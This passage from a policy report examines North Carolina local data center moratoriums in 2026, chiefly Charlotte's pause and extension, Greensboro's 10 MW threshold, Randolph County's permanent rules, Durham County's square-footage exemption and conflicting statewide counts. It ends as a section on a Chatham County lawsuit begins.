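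Staff briefed the council on May 11. Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026) reported that data centers were allowed by right in eight of the city's zoning districts, including next to homes. The council had invited Duke Energy, the region's electric utility, but nobody from the company came. Members voted to go ahead with a hearing on a 150-day pause. Ajmera had wanted 90 days, but Lyles had said in April that staff needed three to six months to produce recommendations.

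Charlotte had less legal room to restrict data centers than most of the places that had already paused them. Its ordinance already defined data centers and named the districts where they could go, which gave many landowners a permitted use that the 2024 down-zoning limit now protects. Ajmera told the council that the city was leading on definitions but "being reactive" about protecting neighborhoods.

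The council's politics were changing too. Lyles, who had easily won a fifth term the previous November, announced in early May that she would resign in June (WFAE, 2026). Fahey (2026) wrote in *Data center pause highlights growth debate* that local politicians needed the support of influential Democratic groups before a competitive mayoral race in 2027. Douglas Welton, who chairs the city's planning commission, thought the council had started to break into factions, some friendlier to growth than others. WFAE's *Charlotte votes raise questions about business influence and ‘the Charlotte Way’* (2026) describes a wider argument over whether elected officials had deferred too much to business.

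On June 8 the council unanimously approved the pause. Fahey reported that it was believed to be the first citywide moratorium on new development in Charlotte's modern history. Council member Renee Johnson, who had missed the April vote, said she used to call a moratorium "the 'm word.'" Rob Nanfelt, who directs a real estate and building trade group, called the council's recent trend "very anti-business". That seems too strong as an explanation of this vote, because the council also voted 10–1 that night to give $2.9 million in incentives to the freight company Averitt Express and $1 million to the investment firm Capital Group. The April objections had mostly been about missing information, and by June staff had supplied a list of projects and a work plan.

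### The arguments on May 26

About 50 people protested outside the government center before the hearing, and 36 signed up to speak. Five speakers opposed a pause, according to a Charlotte Ledger count cited in Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*.

Water was a major argument for a pause because the city was in a drought and had restricted water use. Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, who leads an environmental group focused on the river that runs past the city, said only the companies could see how much water data centers used. Residents also expressed concern about electricity bills, noise, heat and groundwater. Some wanted the council to rescind approvals it had already given.

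Kasey Moraveck of the Southern Environmental Law Center made the most specific proposal, asking the council to create a separate land use category for hyperscale data centers and require a special use permit for them. WHQR's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026) explains that the public got a hearing only when a project needed a rezoning, and that a special use permit would add one. Lovelady left open whether such a change reduces the permitted uses, and the answer determines whether the city can apply it to land where data centers are already allowed by right.

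Opponents of the pause spoke over shouting and boos. Collin Brown, a land use attorney, said data centers were becoming critical infrastructure, like utilities and roads. Larry Shaheen, a commercial real estate lawyer, pointed to the tax revenue data centers bring the city and told the council it could not halt a project already under way.

Opponents also complained that residents were applying facts about hyperscale campuses to every data center. The complaint was fair in the case of the Hood Road project, which drew much of the anger. American Tower's building would use no more than 1 percent of the power of either hyperscale campus. The company told WSOC-TV in April that it planned closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and equipment about as loud as an office building's. The project also needed a rezoning, so the council could have refused it without a moratorium.

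Despite the booing, the two sides partly agreed on this. NAIOP Charlotte, a commercial real estate association, argues in *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026), a summary for public officials, that sound policy starts by distinguishing small edge installations from hyperscale campuses. The riverkeeper's written comments also recommended a tiered approach, but Charlotte's ordinance has a single category.

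### What the pause stops

The city's development ordinance calls data centers "telecommunications and data storage facilities". According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the ordinance defines these as facilities that only employees enter and that house computer systems and related equipment for transmitting and receiving information. The definition includes telephone switching systems, cloud storage and server farms, and has no minimum size in square feet or megawatts.

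During the pause the city does not accept, process or approve applications for new facilities of this kind. Existing data centers can keep operating, and projects approved before June 8 can go ahead. In *Charlotte needs time to get data center policy right*, Sustain Charlotte, a local nonprofit that supported the pause, favored limiting it to buildings whose primary use is data processing. Staff proposed an exemption for a business's or hospital's internal computing for the same purpose.

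The City of Charlotte's June presentation sorted the four projects in the pipeline this way:

| Project | Building size | Expected power | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse, University City | 1.25 million sq ft | 300–500 MW | Exempt | Council approved its zoning plan in 2023 |
| Digital Realty, Moores Chapel Road | 2.34 million sq ft, plus offices | 400 MW | Exempt | Council approved its zoning plan in 2025 |
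| Digital Uptown | 165,000 sq ft | 12 MW | Exempt | By-right project already in permitting |
| American Tower, Hood Road | Up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 MW | Paused | Rezoning still pending |

The exempt projects total between 712 and 912 MW, while the pause held up 3 MW, less than half of one percent of the power in the city's known pipeline. The moratorium mainly affected applications that nobody had filed yet, especially those for by-right projects in the eight districts, which the council would otherwise never have voted on.

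The uptown project shows how much the exemptions depended on the city's choices. Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig told a council committee on June 1 that any project with a full set of construction plans submitted before the pause would be exempt, WFAE reported (Anderson, 2026). The statute does not require this exemption for a building without a permit.

In response to residents who wanted approvals rescinded, council member Victoria Watlington wrote that once the city approves a project and the owner spends millions relying on that approval, "you can't take that back" without documented evidence of an imminent threat, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council will hold a vote* (2026).

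### The University Place site and its water

At the May 11 briefing, staff said a data center under construction near University Place in northeast Charlotte could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* compares that to the daily use of about 4,000 homes.

WFAE did not name the project, but the location fits PowerHouse, which American Real Estate Partners is building in University City. The developer plans five two-story data centers and expects to finish the first in April 2027. Axios put the campus at up to 1.5 million square feet, somewhat more than the city's figure. WHQR reported that PowerHouse and the Digital Realty campus would each be larger than any data center operating in the state.

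The staff figure is an upper estimate for the hottest part of the year, so multiplying it by 365 would overstate annual use. A summer peak is still the right number for judging whether the water system could handle a drought.

It also leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Catawba Riverkeeper's *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* estimates this for the 400 MW campus on Moores Chapel Road. The nearby Catawba Nuclear Station uses about 30 million gallons a day to produce 2,300 MW, so 400 MW would take about 5.2 million gallons a day. That is more than four times the staff's summer peak for the University Place site. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the campus runs at full power and gets all its electricity from a plant like Catawba, but it is a good reason to be wary of any water rule that covers only the water piped into the building.

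The moratorium does not affect this site. Antoinette Mingo, who lives less than two miles away, told WSOC-TV that she had little opportunity to learn about the project or weigh in when the council approved it in 2023. It is not entirely clear how much of the campus is exempt. Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026) mentions only the first phase of PowerHouse as exempt, while staff listed the whole campus. The difference could affect the later buildings if the 2023 plan's protection expires before the developer has permits for them.

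### Research, a task force and no new rules

The city divided the 150 days in half. From June 8 to August 22, staff would study the effects of data centers and the rules other communities had adopted. From August 23 to November 5, staff would propose any necessary changes to the city code, and the council would hold a hearing and vote. Charlotte's Office of Sustainability led a staff team that included planners, the water utility, city attorneys and the county's public health department.

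The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization, wrote a report for the city that outlines the known effects of data centers and what other local governments are doing about them. The report assesses some environmental effects specific to Charlotte but, according to the City of Charlotte, makes no direct recommendations for changing the city's policies or regulations. The city had originally promised such recommendations from a consultant, and it now intends to hire one to help with detailed requirements and policy language.

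On August 3, staff gave the council their own account of data centers' environmental effects in the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026). Cooling systems that use less energy tend to use more water, and vice versa, so a rule meant to reduce one can increase the other. AI computing uses more power in the same space than ordinary cloud computing and needs different cooling. Noise varies with a site's design and surroundings, and backup generators that burn fossil fuels emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The slides don't quantify any of these effects for Charlotte, although setting a noise limit or buffer distance requires numbers.

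The most useful part of the August presentation was a sorting of possible rules by whether the city had the power to adopt them:

| Subject | The city can | Still under evaluation | The city cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Require a conservation plan with the application | Require continuing reports of water use | Require a specific cooling system |
| Zoning | Require notices or meetings for neighbors | Redefine data centers and add requirements for high-intensity ones | Remove data centers from districts that now allow them |
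| Energy | Require a conservation plan | Rules in a pending state bill | Require a specific cooling system |
| Noise | Update the noise ordinance; require a mitigation plan | Limits on low-frequency hum | Eliminate noise completely |
| Air | Require an impact assessment | Allow fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies and testing | Change air quality rules without state or federal authorization |

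Much of the "can" column is paperwork. A conservation plan describes what a developer intends, but it saves no water unless someone checks and enforces it. Staff warned that the city would probably need outside reviewers for these plans and would have to work out continuing compliance reports. Speakers in May had asked for a separate category for large data centers, which was still under evaluation because of the down-zoning limit.

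Public involvement began late. A focus group of environmentalists, developers, academics, utility experts and residents met on July 9. Its members included a vice president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association. Staff then proposed a 20-member task force that would review nine sections of policy with experts and recommend changes. Its first proposed meeting was August 14, just over a week before the research phase was due to end.

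The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026) lists 19 task force members. Eleven represent council districts or hold at-large seats. The other eight are from UNC Charlotte, the planning commission, city advisory committees, business district groups and the environmental group CleanAIRE NC. No member is listed as affiliated with a data center company. The city scheduled seven task force meetings, a survey, an online comment map and six public sessions in September, four in person and two virtual.

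On August 5 the city still described a schedule that would allow new rules by the deadline. The City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026) says the city would post the task force's recommendation and a draft policy, and that the council could act near November 5. On September 8 staff asked the council's Transportation, Planning and Development Committee for more time. The city had reached only the first of the six public sessions on its calendar.

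Charlotte was supposed to update its rules during the pause but had not done so by November 5. The schedule was probably too short. It allowed 75 days to draft code changes, consult residents, hold a hearing and vote, and the people meant to advise on the draft were still holding their first meetings when that period began.

### The extension

The committee backed an extension of up to nine months. Craig said staff needed to work on air pollution monitoring and permissible noise levels, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). The task force wanted time to gather more public comment, coordinate with state agencies and study other cities' policies. WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals* reported that the task force also argued for changing all the city's data center rules at once, because piecemeal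 changes could lead to further moratoriums and leave businesses uncertain.

By late September the city's reasons were more technical. It needed time to examine WRI's research and to study tools such as capacity verification and cooling standards, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). Cooling standards may be hard to adopt, since staff had told the council in August that the building code prevented the city from requiring particular cooling systems. A standard for results, such as a cap on noise or water use, might avoid that problem.

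Turner (2026) reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that at the public hearing on October 12, residents asked the council to extend the pause and workers asked it to let the pause end. Data center construction has given Jessica Wilson, a union electrician, steady work in assignments of 18 to 24 months, and she told WSOC-TV that it had helped her buy a house. She also said she didn't want to build anything that would hurt her child or her community. Ulysses Agard, who lives very close to the Hood Road site, wanted the extension because of noise and the demand on utilities.

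Opinion was more evenly divided across the state than among the crowds in Charlotte. In a SurveyUSA poll of North Carolina adults that October, 43 percent favored encouraging data centers or allowing them if the companies paid their full costs, and 42 percent favored a temporary pause or opposed more development, according to WSOC-TV's *City Council plans to vote on whether to extend data center pause* (2026). The poll did not measure opinion in Charlotte itself.

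The council voted unanimously on October 26 to extend the pause to no later than October 18, 2027. The original pause lasted 150 days, from June 8 to November 5. The extension adds 347 days, for a total of 497, or a little over 16 months. A nine-month extension, which was discussed in September, would have brought the total to about 423 days.

Council members mainly said they were waiting to see whether the General Assembly would change local governments' powers, regulate data centers itself or pass a proposed two-year statewide moratorium, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Mazuera Arias hoped the legislature would restore some of the city's authority over land use. Danté Anderson called data centers an economic opportunity, and some council members passed on labor unions' complaints that the pause was depriving union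 members of work.

Turner (2026) reported in *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* that Owens, who in April had doubted that the city should send the message of a moratorium, now said the council had no other option. Under the law at the time, that was close to right, because letting the pause end without new rules would have reopened the eight districts to by-right projects under the old standards.

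To renew the pause lawfully, the city must have taken the reasonable steps it promised, and new facts must warrant more time. In their August slides, staff described the first condition more loosely, as "good-faith efforts" toward the goals of the pause. Charlotte has a fairly strong case that it met the first condition, because it formed the staff team, obtained the WRI report, convened the task force and held all six public sessions. A challenger could argue that the second half of the plan was for code changes and that the council never voted on any, but the city promised only changes that proved necessary.

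The second condition, new facts, is harder to meet. Waiting for the legislature is a weak new fact, because staff had already told the council in June about at least nine data center bills and a possible revision of the down-zoning limit. The WRI findings are better evidence, as are any technical problems staff found while drafting standards. Driggs said the council had "the freedom of the duration of the moratorium" to do what it thought necessary. If he meant that the council could choose any length, the statute is stricter than that. The moratorium's total length also passes one year in June 2027, and courts might then be more skeptical of it under *Tahoe-Sierra*.

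During the extension, staff will consult more experts and coordinate with the agencies that regulate what the city cannot. The task force will review research and consolidate its recommendations. At the end of October, the city had not published a timeline for the next round of public meetings, and Mayfield was still waiting to hear how far a data center would have to be from existing and proposed homes.

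## Greensboro, Randolph County and the count of more than 30, summer 2026

### Greensboro's 180-day pause

About two months after Charlotte paused data centers of every size, Greensboro's council considered a pause that would cover only those drawing more than 10 MW. On August 3, the council voted unanimously to hold a hearing two weeks later on the 120-day pause. Council member Crystal Black called the plan a "balanced solution" that would protect residents and keep up the city's economic momentum, according to Diaz (2026), in *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to address data centers*.

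On August 17, the council heard a long series of speakers and continued the hearing to the next day, according to Govly's online meeting summary, *Special City Council Meeting 08-17-26* (2026). On the evening of August 18, members most likely amended the proposed 120-day moratorium to 180 days and adopted it. A City of Greensboro notice gives that date for the council's approval of a 180-day moratorium and mentions no earlier vote. However, Govly's *City Council Meeting 08-18-26* (2026) describes the council lengthening a "previously adopted" moratorium from 120 days to 180, which implies that members had already passed the shorter one.

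The vote was 8–0 with one recusal, according to an August roundup by TradesmenUp, a recruiting company for the building trades. The pause ends on February 14, 2027.

Most speakers wanted a 32-month moratorium and raised concerns about water and energy use, noise, surveillance and the small number of local jobs. Northampton County had adopted a pause of that length in May, and the Lake Tahoe moratoria in *Tahoe-Sierra* also totaled 32 months. If the number comes from that case, it is a poor guide to what Greensboro could do, because the US Supreme Court was interpreting the Constitution and North Carolina's statute is stricter about length.

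The council used the pause to hold work sessions. On September 10, the city's water director and a planner from the engineering firm Arcadis were to discuss water and wastewater. The September 24 session was on state policy, with an official from the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality. Both sessions began at 3 p.m. on a Thursday, and residents could also attend online.

Griffin reported in *Will Greensboro City Council extend data center moratorium?* that some council members saw no need for an extension as the deadline approached. But on December 2, Moody (2026) reported in *Greensboro considers expanding data center moratorium* on a proposal to add six months and cover all data centers. That would drop the 10 MW threshold and extend the pause to about mid-August 2027. The council would need new facts to justify the extra time. Because the pause has never covered smaller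 data centers, the change would in effect be their first moratorium, and the council would be safest writing separate findings for them.

### The 10 MW threshold and the Dream Center

Greensboro's pause stops the city from accepting, processing or approving development applications for data centers and similar uses above the power threshold. In Charlotte, the same rule would have exempted the 3 MW Hood Road site and covered the 12 MW uptown project, if that project had not already been in permitting. Charlotte's actual pause covered the Hood Road site but not the uptown project. Greensboro's threshold also exempts most hospitals and ordinary businesses that want to enlarge a server room, so the city did not need a separate exemption for them.

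The weakness is that staff must classify a building before it is built, using a number that can change. The Dream Center, a project in east Greensboro, has had at least three such numbers.

ImpactData, a Georgia company, announced the Dream Center in 2022 as a data center combined with space for education and job training. That August, the council voted 9–0 to offer it $530,359 in incentives in return for 28 jobs, or about $19,000 a job. The data center was to draw 9 MW, according to *impacted data* (battlegrounddrafts, 2026), a local blog post sharply critical of the deal. Five months after the vote, Gateway Research Park's *ImpactData Partners with Guilford County Schools on Dream Center Campus* (2023) described a 10 MW data center in a 115,000-square-foot development costing more than $130 million. *ImpactData Greensboro Dream Center*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map,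 lists the same floor area but 20 MW of computing capacity in the first phase, with room to grow past 300 MW.

The pause would apply to the Dream Center at 20 MW, but not at 9 MW or exactly 10 MW. Even the 10 MW figure is ambiguous, because developers often state only the power available to the computers, and the building also draws power from the grid for cooling.

For now the question is mostly theoretical. City Attorney Lora Cubbage told the council that the project's site plan had expired in 2025 and that staff had received no updates. The developers were supposed to start building by the end of 2026, but Cubbage saw "no indication that that's happening at all", according to WHQR's *Greensboro data center moratorium raises questions about Dream Center project* (2026). The land is zoned public and institutional, so a project that was mainly a data center would also need rezoning.

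WHQR reported that the pause's effect on the project was unclear, though most of the answer seems to be in the statute. According to Govly, the expansion had no vested rights or active permits, so none of the exemptions appears to apply, and a new site plan for anything above 10 MW would have to wait until the pause ends. The city's incentive offer expires on December 31, six weeks earlier.

This project also led to the only recusal, by Mayor Pro Tem Denise Turner Roth, who sits on the board of Gateway Research Park, the research campus where ImpactData planned to build. Roth maintained that she had no "actual or direct conflict of interest" but stepped aside from all future data center votes to protect public confidence in them. Her caution was reasonable because the park's board endorsed the Dream Center in February 2022, about when she appears to have joined, and Cubbage believed that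 the board, not the city, had approved the project.

### Randolph County writes rules without a pause

On the night that Greensboro's council scheduled its hearing, commissioners in Randolph County, just to the south, unanimously adopted permanent rules for data centers but no moratorium. No company had applied to build a data center there. More than 30 people spoke at a hearing of nearly three hours, and most of them opposed any data center, according to Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026).

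Speakers kept asking why the board didn't refuse data centers. County Attorney Ben Morgan told them that the board could pass an ordinance refusing them, but a court would probably overturn it. The county's strategy was to be as restrictive as the law allowed. A resident asked what wording would do that and still hold up in court, but Morgan offered no specific wording.

Morgan's objection to a ban was sound. Randolph had added data centers to its zoning code in a routine update in April 2024, a few months before the down-zoning limit took effect. Wherever the code allows data centers, the county now cannot remove that use without the landowner's consent. But at least a dozen speakers had asked for a moratorium, which state law expressly permits, and Morgan's objection does not apply to one. The better practical argument against a moratorium was that the county had less need for extra time,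 because no application was pending and a set of standards was ready for a vote.

An applicant's impact study must identify and assess the effects on homes, schools, hospitals, churches, parks and similar places within 1,000 feet of any outdoor equipment. Senate Bill 730, a pending state bill, would set the distance at 500 feet, so the county's study covers roughly four times as much land. A developer who finds a school 300 feet away must assess the effects on it, but the study rule does not itself impose a setback that would require moving the equipment.

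Before construction, a licensed acoustic engineer must measure the existing sound at the site, including its individual frequencies and tones. Afterward, noise at the property line may not exceed that baseline or 60 decibels, whichever is greater. Because the limit is the greater of the two, the baseline matters only at sites that are already louder than 60 decibels. At a rural site with a background level of 40 decibels, the data center may still reach 60, which most people would hear as about four times as loud. Brian Munley, a physician who has lived in the county for 30 years, told the board that sound surveys often leave out low frequencies, which he said disrupt sleep and concentration. The baseline study may record them, but an overall decibel limit does little to restrict them.

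**Cooling.** A data center must use closed-loop water or liquid cooling, certified by a professional engineer, and disclose its water source and estimated daily water use. Charlotte's staff had concluded that the building code prevented their city from requiring a particular cooling system. If they were right, a developer could raise the same objection in Randolph, unless the legislature enacts a statewide closed-loop requirement. Several speakers doubted that closed-loop systems are fully closed. Micah Day of Randleman worried that anti-corrosion chemicals from the systems could further pollute the Deep River, where he said E. coli levels already made swimming unsafe.

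Generators may run only during outages and for up to four hours of testing a month, and a data center must connect to the existing grid before it can get a final certificate of occupancy. Together, these rules keep out data centers powered by on-site gas turbines.

If a data center stops operating for 12 months in a row, the county treats it as abandoned unless the owner can show an intent to resume. The applicant must post a bond, letter of credit or insured escrow account for the estimated cost of removal plus 10 percent. An engineer reviews the amount every five years.

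During the meeting, commissioners added the most powerful rule, which requires every proposed data center to go through conditional zoning, whatever the property's current zoning. The elected board will therefore hold a hearing on each proposal and can refuse it. Under a special use permit, an applicant who met the written standards would have had a strong claim to approval, and any appeal would have gone to Superior Court rather than to the commissioners.

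The conditional zoning rule is also the most open to legal challenge. If a district previously allowed data centers with a special use permit, requiring a rezoning arguably takes that use away from every owner there. A court could strike down the rule and leave the noise and cooling standards in place, but residents would lose the guaranteed hearing.

Commissioners planned another hearing, only on data centers, after the legislature resolves Senate Bill 730, or sooner if a developer applies. Randolph's standards have no end date, so the board doesn't face a deadline like the one that led to Charlotte's extension.

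### Pauses of 60 days to two years

Other boards mostly chose moratoriums that summer, and the lengths varied more than they had in the spring.

| Place | Adopted | Length | Vote | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durham (city) | Early May; extended June 15 | 60 days, then 12 months | Unanimous in May | Also covers crypto mining |
| Davie County | Early July | 1 year | Unanimous | Residents organized as "Davie Against Data" |
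| Mount Airy | July 16 | 60 days | Approved | A city in Surry County |
| Surry County | July 20 | 2 years | Unanimous | Adopted four days after Mount Airy's pause |
| Edgecombe County | August 3 | 2 years | 5–0 | Developer had already withdrawn |
| Alamance County | August 17 | 1 year | Unanimous | Board had also weighed 2 years |
| Yadkin County | Mid-August | 2 years | Approved | Two projects in Yadkinville continue |
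| Greensboro | August 18 | 180 days | 8–0 | Only above 10 MW |
| Durham County | August 24 | 9 months | 4–1 | Exempts sites under 100,000 sq ft |
| Whiteville | August 25 | 12 months | Approved | Also covers crypto mining |
| Cary | August 27 | 18 months | Unanimous | Council had ordered a draft in May |
| McDowell County | About August | 6 months | Unanimous | Planning board had recommended 1 year |

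Hearings tended to lengthen the proposed moratoriums. Three days before the August 17 hearings, WFAE listed the proposals as 120 days in Greensboro, six months in Alamance and one year in Yadkin. All three boards adopted longer moratoriums, and Alamance and Yadkin doubled theirs to one year and two years.

In McDowell County, in the western foothills, commissioners instead cut the planning board's recommended moratorium from a year to six months. Commissioner David Walker proposed the shorter period so that the planners would return sooner with a "good solid document" on water, electricity, noise and the environment. The McDowell News' *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium* places the vote on a Monday but gives no date. The article reports that the issue is expected to return in February or March 2027, which would put the vote in about August 2026. The county had no proposals to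 review. County Manager Ashley Wooten told residents, much as Morgan had in Randolph, that the county could not ban a use the law already allowed.

Surry County and its largest city, Mount Airy, adopted moratoriums of very different lengths within a week of each other. Mount Airy adopted a 60-day moratorium on July 16, according to WFDD's *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development* (2026). Without an extension, it would have ended in mid-September. Sixty days is the longest pause a board can adopt under the lighter notice rules, but it leaves little time to draft an ordinance and hold hearings on it. The county's two-year moratorium, reported in Diaz's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium* (2026), runs to July 2028.

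Something similar happened in Yadkin County, next to Surry. The county adopted its two-year pause in mid-August, but two projects in the town of Yadkinville continued, according to *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* (Laissle, 2026). Towns generally control development within their own limits, so a county pause does not cover the areas where water and sewer lines are often easiest to find.

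In Davie County, southwest of Winston-Salem, Commissioner Mark Jones objected more to the scale of development than to data centers themselves. He said rural Davie did not need a 600-acre industrial campus of any kind, even one "making widgets" (Laissle, 2026, *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium*). By that reasoning, a rule about the size of industrial sites would suit the county better than a rule about data centers.

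In Edgecombe County, in the east, Energy Storage Solutions proposed a 300 MW data center in 2025 on county-owned land at the Kingsboro Business Park. Residents formed Edgecombe Neighbors for Data Center Accountability, and the county set up an advisory committee and ran a public survey. The developer then withdrew its offer to buy the land, and on August 3 the five commissioners present, out of seven, approved a two-year moratorium without discussion. As in Apex, the moratorium was not what stopped the project. The county could also have blocked it without a moratorium by declining to sell the land.

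A two-year pause gives a small planning staff time to do careful work. It also lasts through the legislature's 2027 session, which some supporters considered. Katey Zimmerman, the Pamlico-Tar Riverkeeper, hoped the down-zoning law "would no longer be an issue when the moratorium ends", according to Sound Rivers' *Edgecombe Co. passes 2-year data center moratorium* (2026). Waiting for the legislature is a weak legal reason for a two-year pause, since no county can say when legislators will act.

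Cary's 18-month pause raises the same issue to a lesser degree. Price (2026) reported in *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development* that the vote was unanimous. A board that promised drafts and hearings throughout such a pause would be in a better position than one that chose a long pause with a vague plan.

Durham City Council members wanted a 24-month moratorium, but staff told them that the city's development ordinance capped moratoriums at 12 months. On June 15, they extended the original 60-day pause to 12 months and amended the ordinance to remove the cap, so any further extension will have to satisfy only state law.

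### The dispute over 100,000 square feet in Durham County

The definition of a data center matters far more in Durham County than in most places that adopted pauses. Jones (2026) estimates in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* that the county already has 15 to 20 data centers. Most are "enterprise" centers, which serve a single company, or small edge sites. The county also contains part of Research Triangle Park, a campus of nearly 400 companies that rely heavily on data processing.

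The nine-month pause covers new data centers, and expansions of existing ones, beyond 100,000 total square feet. News reports date the vote to Tuesday, August 25, but Jones, the deputy county manager, and Laidlaw (2026), in *In Durham County, Debate Around Data Centers Focuses on the Research Economy*, date it to Monday, August 24. The square footage rule was one of four exemptions the board included to accommodate the research economy.

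The Research Triangle Foundation, which runs Research Triangle Park, asked commissioners to "pass the moratorium as written", including its exemption. According to Jones, the board considered banning all data centers but worried that this would hold back companies that want to build or expand smaller ones, especially in Research Triangle Park and Treyburn Corporate Park. Hyperscale centers typically occupy at least 200,000 square feet, so a 100,000-square-foot limit should stop them while letting a drug company enlarge its computer rooms.

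Residents at the meeting asked the board to remove the exemption. The Haw River Assembly, a river conservation group, argues in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effect on a river. Water use depends on how much power the computers draw and how the building cools them. A dense 99,000-square-foot building with evaporative cooling could use far more water than an air-cooled one twice its size. The group adds that a developer could split a campus into several buildings, each just under the limit.

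Power demand per square foot varies widely among other North Carolina projects. Charlotte's 12 MW uptown project would draw about 73 watts per square foot, while the PowerHouse campus would draw 240 to 400. At those rates, a 99,000-square-foot building could need anywhere from 7 to 40 MW. The Dream Center's planned power doubled with no change in its floor area.

Less water is at stake than the group's argument might suggest. The group estimates that the Apex proposal would use up to a million gallons a day for 300 MW and lose about a third of that to evaporation. At the same rate, a 40 MW building would use about 130,000 gallons a day, roughly as much as 440 homes by the measure WFAE used in Charlotte. That is a lot for a county in a severe drought, though not enough to drain a reservoir. When the board voted, Little River Reservoir was more than 12 feet below normal and the city was buying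 water from Cary. Residents had been under mandatory restrictions since June, but a data center below the threshold did not have to disclose how much water it expected to withdraw.

The objection about splitting a campus is harder to judge. The word "total" in the county's description suggests that buildings on one site count together, but a developer could still divide a campus among separate parcels or companies. Whether that would work depends largely on how the ordinance defines a single data center.

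The Haw River Assembly wants the county to replace floor area with thresholds for water withdrawal and electrical load. It also wants every applicant to disclose its water source, its daily withdrawal and the chemicals in its cooling discharge. These requirements would be a better basis for permanent rules. Electrical load alone, the measure Greensboro chose, would not be enough because two 10 MW buildings with different cooling systems can use very different amounts of water. Meanwhile, the county could have protected the park's companies with an exemption based on purpose. Charlotte's staff had proposed one for facilities that mainly support a business's own operations, which would not cover a commercial data center that fit within 99,000 square feet.

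The city's pause has no reported exemption based on floor area, so a 90,000-square-foot data center might be able to proceed outside the city limits but not inside them. The same planning department serves both governments, and both pauses end in May 2027. Staff expected to have a draft ordinance by December, begin the adoption process in January and finish by May. They are also working with the Central Pines Regional Council on a model ordinance that other governments in the region could use.

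### Why the counts differ

By late summer, news stories about almost any new moratorium included a statewide total, and the totals were hard to reconcile. Carolina Journal's figure of more than 30 is the best known. The same month, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported a much lower total from the National League of Cities. In November, WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) cited a much higher one from the television station WJZY.

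| When | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | *North Carolina Moratoria* | 19 measures, 13 in force | All infrastructure moratoriums the tracker found, including ended crypto pauses |
| June | Carolina Public Press | "Dozens" | Data center pauses in the previous six months |
| July | Laissle | At least 12 | Counties only, over the previous year |
| August | Carolina Journal | More than 30 | Local governments since February |
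| August | Route Fifty | At least 10 | Places that had adopted or only proposed a pause |
| Early September | North State Journal, cited by TradesmenUp | 34 | 14 counties and 20 municipalities |
| Early September | Independent tracker, cited by TradesmenUp | 40 measures, 32 active | Data center, crypto and battery storage measures |
| November 3 | WJZY, cited by WFAE | 56, plus Mooresville | "Municipalities" with data center moratoriums |

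Some of the gap comes from different definitions of a data center moratorium. The independent tracker, probably a later version of *North Carolina Moratoria*, includes measures on crypto mining and battery storage, such as a battery measure in the city of Wilson. It lists 37 places: 16 counties, five cities, 15 towns and one tribal government. That is more than the 32 active measures, so the list must include some places whose pauses had ended.

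The tribal government is presumably the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose Tribal Council passed an indefinite moratorium on May 7, according to WFDD's *EBCI passes indefinite moratorium on data centers* (2026). Mary "Missy" Crowe, a resident who supported it, pointed to other data centers in the state and the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis. The state law requiring counties and cities to set an end date does not govern the tribe. The moratorium should therefore be included in a count of places in North Carolina where a developer cannot build, but not in a count of local governments under state law.

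A total of governments that "have adopted" moratoriums still includes a 60-day pause like Mount Airy's after it expires. The total therefore becomes a less reliable guide to how many moratoriums are in force as more pauses end. The April tracker separated past measures from current ones, but Carolina Journal published no list, so readers cannot tell whether its total includes expired pauses or Clay County's permanent ban. Because the total starts in February, it would leave out Gates County, which adopted its pause in 2025.

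Carolina Journal also wrongly reported that the pauses last from several months to one year. Northampton County had already adopted a 32-month pause in May, and Surry County a two-year pause in July. Edgecombe and Yadkin counties adopted two-year pauses in August.

WJZY's count of 56 municipalities probably includes counties, although in North Carolina "municipality" means only a city, town or village. If the station used the word strictly, the number of municipalities with pauses nearly tripled in two months, from 20 to 57 once Mooresville is added. If it included counties, the total would still have grown by 23 in two months, about twice the pace of August, and part of that growth could come from counting expired pauses or crypto rules.

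The National League of Cities' figure is low because its tracker collects examples from around the country to help cities learn from one another, and its "at least 10" is a minimum. Local records and news reports on the spring and summer pauses already name more than 20 places, so the low figure is not evidence that the other counts are inflated.

North State Journal's count is the most useful for measuring growth because the newspaper counted twice, a month apart. It found moratoriums in 11 counties and 17 municipalities in early August, then in 14 counties and 20 municipalities in early September, an increase from 28 to 34. Carolina Journal's "more than 30" fits between those totals. North Carolina has 100 counties, so about one in seven had a moratorium by September.

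These totals don't measure how much of the state is closed to data centers. Durham's city and county pauses cover neighboring land under different rules and count as two. Greensboro counts as one, although it still accepts applications for data centers of up to 10 MW. Randolph County isn't counted because it has no moratorium, but every data center there now needs the elected board's approval.

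## The Chatham County lawsuit and the legal limits of a pause

Chatham County's pause appears to be the only one in the state that a developer has challenged in court. Eco TIP West LLC, a land development company, sued the county on April 23, 2026, ten weeks after the commissioners adopted their 12-month moratorium. By September 19, a state judge had ruled for the company.

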